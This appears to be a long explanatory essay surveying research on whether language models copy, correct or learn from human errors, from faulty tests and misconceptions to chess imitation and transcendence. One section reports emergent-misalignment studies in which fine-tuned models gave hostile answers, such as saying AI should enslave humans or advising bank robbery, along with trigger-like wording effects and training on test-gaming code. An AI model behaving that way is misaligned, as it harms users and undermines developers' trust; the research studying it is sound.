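Models also defer to faulty code they wrote themselves. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write programs and then tests for the faulty ones. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught 14%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The 25% rate is low partly because the study selected faults that were hard to catch. A model may also misread the description in the same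 way when writing the program and the test.

A test that passes only when the code behaves wrongly can hinder a later fix. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. The researchers followed the fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later history, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end.

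One planted fault reversed a condition in a function from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, so that the function raised an error when called with its default settings. The model wrote a test requiring that error. A noisy-channel reader should have suspected a mistake, because hardly anyone designs a function to fail by default and programmers can easily reverse a condition by accident.

However, the procedure pushed the model towards tests that matched the faulty code, because it let the model revise each test up to six times to get it to pass on that code. Programmers also write regression tests partly to record what a program does now, so that later changes don't alter it by accident. A model that follows the code is doing that job as asked. These results are therefore good evidence of a risk in how people use models to write tests, but weaker evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't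 have recognised the faults if asked to look for them.

### Common misconceptions

The programmer who typed `p1` twice did it by accident, but someone who writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis means exactly that.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 paper that introduced a test of the same name, calls it an imitative falsehood when a model repeats a popular false belief. The best model answered 58% of the test's questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, but they did better on control questions of a similar form that didn't invite a misconception, so they weren't simply worse at answering questions. They seem to have become better at predicting what people write, including popular mistakes.

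Post-training can greatly change how often a model repeats human mistakes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. Post-training, which rewarded better answers, improved its score much more, to roughly 60% on the multiple-choice version. The base model had learned from far more material than GPT-3.5 and was better at most other things, so knowledge alone was evidently not enough to make it answer truthfully.

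Newer models' higher scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner et al., 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could get about 80% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true answers were worded differently from the false ones. The test has also been public for years, so developers may have trained on it, deliberately or not. A newer model could also score well and still repeat misconceptions that the test doesn't cover.

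### Worked examples with wrong answers

Users often put a few examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If some labels are wrong, the model can follow them or rely on what it already knows about reviews.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3. Random labels don't suggest any other rule to follow, and the models apparently used the examples to learn what kind of text and labels to expect, while getting the answers mostly from what they had learned in training.

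Large language models can reproduce swapped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models largely ignored the swap, but large ones followed it and labelled new reviews the wrong way round. Post-trained models were more likely to keep the ordinary meanings of the words.

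Following the swapped labels may not be a mistake. Someone who consistently labels good reviews "negative" may have mixed up two spreadsheet columns, or may be using the words as a code. The larger models inferred the rule behind the examples, which is what people usually want when they give examples. To recover the intended labels after a mix-up, a model would also need to judge how likely people are to make that error.

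A model can follow false examples while still computing the right answer internally. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) read provisional answers from the successive layers of a network. In the early layers, the answers were about equally accurate whether the worked examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer, accuracy with the wrong examples dropped. A few attention heads in the late layers copied labels from the false examples. They seemed to be part of the cause, and switching them off reduced the effect. Du and colleagues saw something similar in the sums their small network had memorised.

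### Simulated people who know too much

Some uses of language models require them to reproduce human mistakes. For example, a teacher may want to know where pupils will go wrong, and social scientists have started using language models as stand-ins for survey participants.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked models to play many different people in well-known experiments. The simulated people reproduced several human results, including trouble with sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." But when asked to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, they were far more accurate than real people, whose guesses are spread widely around the answer. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion and found it in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

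#### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models made a similar mistake when predicting people's decisions. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 70% chance of $10. The gamble's expected value, or average payout, is $7, but a cautious person may still take the $5. The researchers asked five models to predict people's choices in such problems and compared the predictions with a large set of recorded choices. Most of the models answered all 9,831 problems.

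When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61, but they greatly overstated how much people calculate. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational, but often in ways that didn't match people's errors. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. In one extra test, GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys, and these predictions were closer to humans' real choices than its predictions for humans were.

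Some of the extra rationality could come from predicting one person at a time. If 60% of people choose the better gamble in every problem, the best guess about any individual is always the better gamble, so even a perfectly informed predictor would describe people as rational 100% of the time. But Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked models what percentage of people would choose each option, so this explanation isn't enough.

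They suggest that the training text is partly responsible, because editing removes mistakes and bad arguments from books and articles before a model is trained on them. Text also contains many explanations of how to choose well and comparatively few records of what people chose. When Binz and Schulz trained a language model further on such records, it predicted people's choices about as well as models built to do so. Language models can evidently learn these human tendencies when the data contain them.

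The same five models were much better at inferring what people want from their choices. They ranked 47 choices among groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets and the person was choosing the least bad option. People assume that others choose rationally when interpreting their behaviour, even though people often don't. A model that makes the same mistaken assumption will therefore agree with people about someone's motives but predict that person's next choice badly.

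#### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) used classic psychology questions to test 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta separately for two kinds of irrationality. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how to update an estimate after new evidence, and had correct answers. Six were about preferences, such as how much risk to accept.

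In the first of a pair of preference questions, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

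More advanced models gave more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten questions right, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational on both kinds of question.

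Bini and colleagues guess that larger models are better at finding the correct answer where one exists, while training on human ratings makes their answers reflect human preferences. Part of the pattern could also come from the questions, which are among the most famous in psychology, so a larger model is more likely to have memorized what people usually answer. That might also be why these results seem to conflict with those on gambles, which used thousands of problems that nobody had written about individually. The study had only ten questions of one kind and six of the other, so the pattern needs replication on new ones.

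These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and later models reason far better. The 2025 comparison found that versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini made near-optimal decisions, which suggests that newer models may simulate people even less well unless they are trained to do it.

#### Chess programs that blunder on purpose

Maia is a chess program trained on human games to predict the moves of ordinary players. It uses the same general design as AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Maia predicts about half of all moves exactly, well above the rate for strong engines used as predictors. The same researchers trained another network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake, and later made Maia's predictions more accurate by adapting it to individual players.

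Chess engines normally search through many possible continuations before they move. Maia's designers left this search out because it made the predictions less human. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have had a similar effect on GPT-4o's predictions about gambles, since in both cases the program worked out a good choice and then predicted that a person who hadn't done that work would choose it too. But when Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, penalised the search for straying from a model of human moves, their program predicted human moves more accurately and played better than imitation alone.

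### What separates the cases

Whether a model repeats an error depends a lot on how systematic the error is. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the Java bugs by type. When the mistake was a wrong operator, the models favoured the fix regardless of which version was in their training data. The correct operator usually follows from what the rest of the code is doing, so a model can learn a general rule. When the mistake was a wrong number, the models tended to favour the version they had seen. Mellum-4B preferred the fix in 87 of 118 cases where the training data contained only the fix, but in 56 of 158 where the data contained only the bug. The surrounding code often doesn't indicate whether a limit should be 30 or 60, so a model has to rely mostly on memory.

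Misconceptions are also systematic, but encyclopedias and textbooks provide competing evidence. The context can affect which a model follows, and a question that sounds like folklore may elicit the folk answer. A descriptive name or a task description can help by giving the model some evidence of the intention apart from the faulty code. The tests for the SciPy function went wrong partly because nearly everything the model received, including the feedback on its attempts, presented the fault as correct.

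Post-training can override both of these influences. The pressure that stops a chatbot from repeating a myth about arthritis could also stop it from giving a believable wrong guess about aluminium, even when a user asks for one. Maia had no such pressure, because its training rewarded it only for predicting the move the person played. Where correctness is harder to define, as with attitudes to risk, post-training may even make a model behave more like a person.

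Only some of the evidence for the influence of post-training compares the same model before and after it. GPT-4's scores on TruthfulQA and some of the results on swapped labels make this comparison, but both date from 2023. The excess rationality about gambles could come from post-training, edited text or step-by-step reasoning. Giving the same gambles to the base and post-trained versions of a current model, with and without reasoning, would help separate these explanations.

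## Do models also infer why the errors were made?

Training on errors can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Besides copying or correcting a mistake, a model might infer what kind of author would make it and then behave like that author elsewhere.

A model that expects more typos from a careless writer is doing something like inferring why the errors were made, and so is a listener who adjusts to a speaker's usual errors. These adjustments last only as long as the document or conversation. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the network itself, so anything the model infers about the author could affect every later conversation.

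### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means answers that are harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

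The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. The researchers chose questions that leave room for a hostile answer, so these rates don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

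Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, so extra training or weaker refusals are not enough to cause the effect. A base model fine-tuned on the insecure code also gave misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training. However, the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task to get anything but code from the base model, which made it harder to tell a hostile answer from more insecure code.

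### The same code, requested for a class

In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Only the apparent reason for the errors differed between the datasets, so a model that simply learned to reproduce flawed code should have behaved the same after training on either one. Betley and colleagues suggest that the perceived intent behind the code affects the model's behavior.

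Bayes' rule shows why the user's request would matter to a model inferring intent. Suppose an honest programmer's code has a security flaw 10% of the time and a malicious programmer's 90% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by nine, so ten in a row multiply them by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. If the user asks for a flaw, both programmers will supply one nearly every time, so the odds stay the same even after 6,000 examples.

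But an incompetent programmer might also leave a flaw 90% of the time. A model can't distinguish incompetence from malice using the code alone, so if it infers malice, it must be relying on something else, such as how often each kind of author appears in its earlier training data.

The control also turned out to cause some misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and confirmed that the model behaved well on the ordinary questions. When they added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 had simply concluded that the author was a helpful teacher, mentioning a class should not have made it misaligned. It seems to have learned some of the bad behaviour and associated it with the classroom wording.

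### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Wrong advice can have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to questions about topics like health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to about 41%.

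A model wrote all this bad advice on request, so the errors were deliberate. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on errors people had made naturally, including faulty mathematics answers and insecure functions from real software. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models also became incoherent. Among models that were still coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Harmless human data had nearly the same effect as flawed human data, so the errors contributed little.

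This is the most reassuring evidence about ordinary human mistakes, but the comparison is imprecise because the human examples differed from the synthetic ones in style and format as well as intent. Coherence also began to decline after only five to ten training steps, so the models that passed the check may have trained too briefly to learn much.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled comparison in *Knowingly Wrong*. They collected wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted them into five levels of wrongness, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the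 mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

The model also became more misaligned the less confidence it had in the answers before training. This fits the idea that it inferred why the author gave wrong answers, since someone who gets a sum slightly wrong has probably made a slip, while someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in the sea is lying or joking. But the answers it had least confidence in were also the strangest, so their strangeness could have caused the greater misalignment instead.

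A second experiment built two datasets around the same falsehood for each of 12 facts. One came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a model given a detailed story in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training, leaving answers that might have come from a liar in the first dataset and from a sincere but misinformed person in the second. Training on the sincere dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

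Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to the model's own beliefs. Misalignment was worst when the fine-tuned model asserted the falsehood while its internal activity still favoured the truth. On this account, misalignment arises because training has made the model say things it represents as false, so the model doesn't need to infer anything about the author. The two datasets also differed in wording, so the experiment can't show that apparent sincerity caused the difference in results.

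The results on subtle errors also conflict. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice, but if models inferred intent, the obvious errors should cause more. This may be partly because their scoring excluded absurd or satirical answers, which were more common after training on obvious errors. Subtly wrong health advice can also be dangerous in a way that a wrong sum is not.

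### Explaining the bad behaviour in advance

If a model becomes misaligned because of what it infers from bad examples, attaching an explanation to those examples might prevent the misalignment. Two research teams developed this idea in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

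In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training data was insecure code, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt nearly eliminated misaligned answers to other questions, though the model still wrote insecure code.

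The benefit depends on the instruction's content, not merely on using different prompts in training and in use. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked, even though it described the assistant as helpful and honest outside programming. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating programs, which pass only the test provided. They trained the base version of Qwen 2 only on cheating solutions, with instructions that asked for cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic training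 setup, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

Tan and colleagues consider two explanations. The instruction may account for the apparent malice, so the model has no reason to infer malice in general. Or the instruction may make the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss and leaves training less to change. The second explanation would also explain the classroom control, because a request for insecure code makes insecure code easy to predict.

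Wichers and colleagues found that, in four of the five cases they measured, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also prevented it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This supports the explanation based on surprise. In the fifth case, the base version of Qwen 2, the method worked even though no instruction produced any cheating before training. The instructions might have made cheating more likely but still too rare to be observed.

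Inoculation can also leave the behaviour in place for some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, and it later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". They also trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. They also did so at a substantial rate when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A model that had understood the training instruction as an explanation for the answers should not respond this way to its opposite. These models seem to have partly associated the behaviour with the instruction's wording.

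### Explanations without an inferred author

Alternatively, becoming worse in general may be easier for a network to learn than becoming worse in one area. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and when not to give it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning models on different bad datasets shifted the models' internal activity in a similar direction. The broad change was also more stable than a narrow one and gave a lower loss.

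Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o but interpret it as a character. An internal feature they call the "toxic persona" is normally active on text such as quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give those answers, because doing so lowers the loss.

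On this view, a general direction and an inferred character could be the same thing described at two levels. But the model may not need a demonstrator to infer the character from. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment without any examples to imitate, by rewarding a model for its own wrong answers. Strengthening whatever internal features produce wrong answers would be enough to cause the misalignment.

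*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the single-direction and the evil-character explanations. In one model, training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced similar internal changes, but training on insecure code produced changes nearly unrelated to those from medical advice. Removing the direction associated with insecure code from the model trained on medical advice increased its share of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

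They also measured how closely each test question resembled the training data, using the original model's internal activity. Fine-tuned models gave more hostile answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and hostility. Models prompted to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Putting the same training content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

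These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against a more limited inference. Someone who gives bad medical advice will probably give bad financial advice too, but the quality of their advice on an unrelated subject is harder to predict. A model that made this kind of inference about its demonstrators would also behave worst on questions similar to its training data. But it is harder to see why rewriting medical advice as code would make its author seem less malicious.

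Another difficulty is that training on harmless opinions can also produce misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues got some from GPT-4.1 after training it on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports rates of 5.9% for a dataset of aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for one of scatological preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malice even from these opinions. Someone who always names the worst music may seem to be mocking the question, but if even a taste in music can count as malicious, the explanation is difficult to test.

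Other findings suggest that the effect is fragile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping most of the intended skill. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length.

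Some of the measured misalignment may also be incompetence. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on wrong advice lowered models' scores on a general knowledge test, while training on a malicious character hardly affected them. A model that has become less capable may give dangerous advice without ill will. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found severe misalignment with little loss of ability.

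The evidence supports a weak version of the claim that models infer why errors were made. Models learn more from errors than how to repeat them, and the stated reason for an error can change what they learn. Format alone can't easily explain the difference between prompts that mention errors and prompts that don't. But most of these results can be explained with fewer assumptions by how surprising the errors are, and the odd triggers suggest that models often learn which words accompany bad behaviour instead of why someone behaved badly. A stronger test would attribute the same wrong answers to an honest beginner in one dataset and to a saboteur in another, with the answers equally predictable from both descriptions. If only the saboteur's answers made the model hostile, surprise could not explain the difference.

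## How can a model outperform the people it imitates?

A model can outperform its demonstrators without working out why they made their mistakes, as long as they don't all make the same ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define what outperforming them would mean. Suppose $k$ people answer the same kinds of question, and every answer earns a reward, such as one point for the best chess move and none for any other. Zhang and colleagues call these people experts, even if they play badly. If $R$ is the average reward, a model $\hat{f}$ trained on experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ transcends them when

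$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

The model must therefore beat the best expert. Beating the average one is not enough.

### Why a perfect copy falls short

Zhang and colleagues first prove that a perfect imitator can't do this by copying alone. They assume that the model has unlimited data and that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The lowest-loss model matches the frequencies in its data, so the probability it gives to answer $y$ for question $x$ is the average of the experts' probabilities:

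$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

At temperature 1, the model's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's reward. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time, which is more often than the weakest player but less often than the strongest.

### Choosing the most common answer

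Lowering the sampling temperature can make a model outperform the expert it imitates. Suppose an expert picks the best of five moves 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also picks the best move 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to $t = 0.5$ squares and rescales the probabilities, so the best move gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. Near zero, the model plays the best move almost every time.

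Zhang and colleagues prove this for any expert who plays perfectly except when, with some fixed probability, they choose a move at random. Because the random choices are spread evenly over all the moves, the best move is still the most common. This holds even if the expert chooses at random 90% of the time, just as a network could learn to read digits from mostly random labels. The model can do this without any information about what makes a move good. Simon, the deaf boy who signed more consistently than his parents, may have improved on his input in a similar way.

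Sampling at low temperature also works for a group of specialists. Suppose each of five experts always answers correctly in a different subject and guesses among ten possible answers in the other four. On a legal question, the lawyer gives the right answer and each of the others has a 10% chance of guessing it. Averaged over the five experts, the right answer has a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28%, and each wrong answer has 8%. Choosing the most probable answer is therefore always correct, while each expert scores 28% across the five subjects. Low temperature acts as a vote in which the most popular answer wins, even with well under half the support.

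Voting fails when people share a mistake, as with the misspelling "miniscule". If 60% of players fall for the same trap and the other 40% find the best move, a model near temperature zero blunders every time, so it does worse than the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if, and only if, always choosing the most common answer earns a higher average reward than the best expert does. This can happen even when the experts share a few errors. In the two chess examples, voting raises the model's score from 60% to 100% in ordinary positions and lowers it from 40% to zero in traps. Both changes are 40 points, so voting raises the average score if traps make up less than half of all positions. In a real game, though, a mistake in one trap can undo all the gains from other positions.

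### Chess models with weak teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each game was a string of characters, and the models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

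At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The researchers also used Stockfish to judge individual moves by the model with the lowest limit:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
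| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average. It made little difference in most positions but added more than five points in some. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

After about fifteen moves, almost every position is new, so the model can't literally take a vote among players who faced it. It has to treat similar positions alike and combine what players did in them. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in the model's internal states, which grouped positions by which side was winning.

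The human-imitating program Maia also plays above the level of its training data. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the version trained on 1100-rated players to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Lichess rates that version 1582 in slow games. But Maia predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of people's terrible blunders. In those positions the blunder is the model's top prediction, so a committee vote would preserve it.

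#### Does the third model show that diversity matters?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not play like a 2000-rated player who does. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that there are many ways for an artificial agent to be mediocre but only a few ways to be optimal.

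Variety in moves is an imperfect measure of whether voting can correct players' mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes varied answers from weakly correlated errors, which are what let a crowd correct its members. If a position has four equally good moves, players' choices may vary widely without any of them being mistakes. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where few positions occur often enough to compare players' moves.

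The third model may also have been too weak to benefit. All three models ended up rated around 1500 or below, which could be the limit for a model of that size that can't see the board. Karvonen (2024) supports this explanation in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, which trained a chess network of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690 and judged that the players were better than the model. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate lack of diversity from lack of capacity.

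The researchers' other tests are consistent with the theory. In a simulation, a simple model learned from five labellers who each applied a slightly different version of the correct rule. The model outperformed the labellers when their errors were diverse and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, but that test didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they were trained on.

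### When people write about what they know

The proof that a perfect copy falls short assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. But in practice, lawyers write most of the text about contracts, and doctors write most of the text about kidneys.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, outperforming both without any voting. If the doctor instead wrote 80% of the legal text and the lawyer 80% of the medical text, the imitator would score 58%, which is worse than either.

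Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, turn this into a condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the first expert's reward on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the share of the text about it that this expert wrote. The model can beat both experts at temperature 1 only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

This means people need to write more about the questions they answer better. In the example, the rewards differ by 0.4 and the shares of text by 0.6, so the average is 0.24. It would be −0.24 if the two wrote mostly about each other's fields.

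Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they call the averaging out of errors skill denoising. Their third category, skill generalisation, covers questions that no single expert could answer. They tested all three in an invented world of people, places and other things, so that no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs such as "The capital of this country is that city", some of which were false.

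#### Denoising and selection

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random part of the facts and had its own false beliefs about the rest. A version of GPT-2 trained on 100 experts, who each knew 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a typical question. If the other 80 spread their errors over 40 possibilities, each wrong answer comes from only about two experts.

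In the selection test, each expert knew a few areas of the invented world, and the researchers varied how closely experts kept to those areas when writing. An expert with accuracy $s$ in an area wrote about a fact there with probability $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$, where a higher $\alpha$ meant keeping more closely to known areas. At $\alpha = 1$, experts never wrote about areas where they knew nothing. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they wrote about a fifth of the facts in such areas. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The models were more accurate when experts kept more closely to the areas they knew.

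Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. The arithmetic supports this only when $\alpha$ is high enough. Suppose one specialist always writes the truth about a fact, and ten other people hold the same false belief about it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the ten produce two false statements for each true one, so the majority answer is false. At $\alpha = 0.95$, they produce one false statement for every two true ones, so the majority answer is true. The experiment is weaker evidence, because the procedure, as described, seems to give each expert different false beliefs instead of shared ones.

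#### Combining what different people know

Skill generalisation means combining facts when no one person knows all of them. One expert might know which country a fictional singer was born in, and another might know that country's currency. To name the currency of the singer's birthplace, a model has to use both facts.

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined questions that a single expert could have answered. On combinations that no expert knew, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which facts appear together. Rewording the individual facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because it could then retrieve one person's fact, name the country, and retrieve the other person's fact. All the models could recall nearly all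 the individual facts, so most of their errors came from failing to combine them.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a case where a model can combine what different people know to answer exactly a question that none of them could answer alone. Each answer is a sum of unknown numbers, each either added or subtracted. Suppose there are two people and three unknowns, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Both people know that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 15$. The first also knows that $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 9$, and the second that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 11$. Neither has enough information to work out $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. An AI model that learns all three equations can add the last two and subtract the first, giving 9 + 11 − 15 = 5.

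Cunningham lists this mechanism, called interpolation, alongside noise and specialisation, which correspond roughly to denoising and selection. Two other mechanisms don't appear in the taxonomy:

- **Better priors.** A model may expect different patterns from those people expect. If it learned from centuries of astronomical records, it might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Asked where Venus will be in June, it might still give the astronomers' answer, while a prompt that began "On June 16th Venus was observed at" might draw out the better prediction.
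- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise a good picture or a persuasive argument without being able to produce one. A model that learned to predict their judgements could then search for something they would judge highly. This search goes beyond imitating what people make.

"Superhuman" can also mean several things, and Cunningham separates four standards:

| Standard | The model's error is no larger than |
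|---|---|
| Weak | the average of everyone's errors |
| Medium | the error of everyone's average answer |
| Strong | the error of the best person overall |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever does best on each question |

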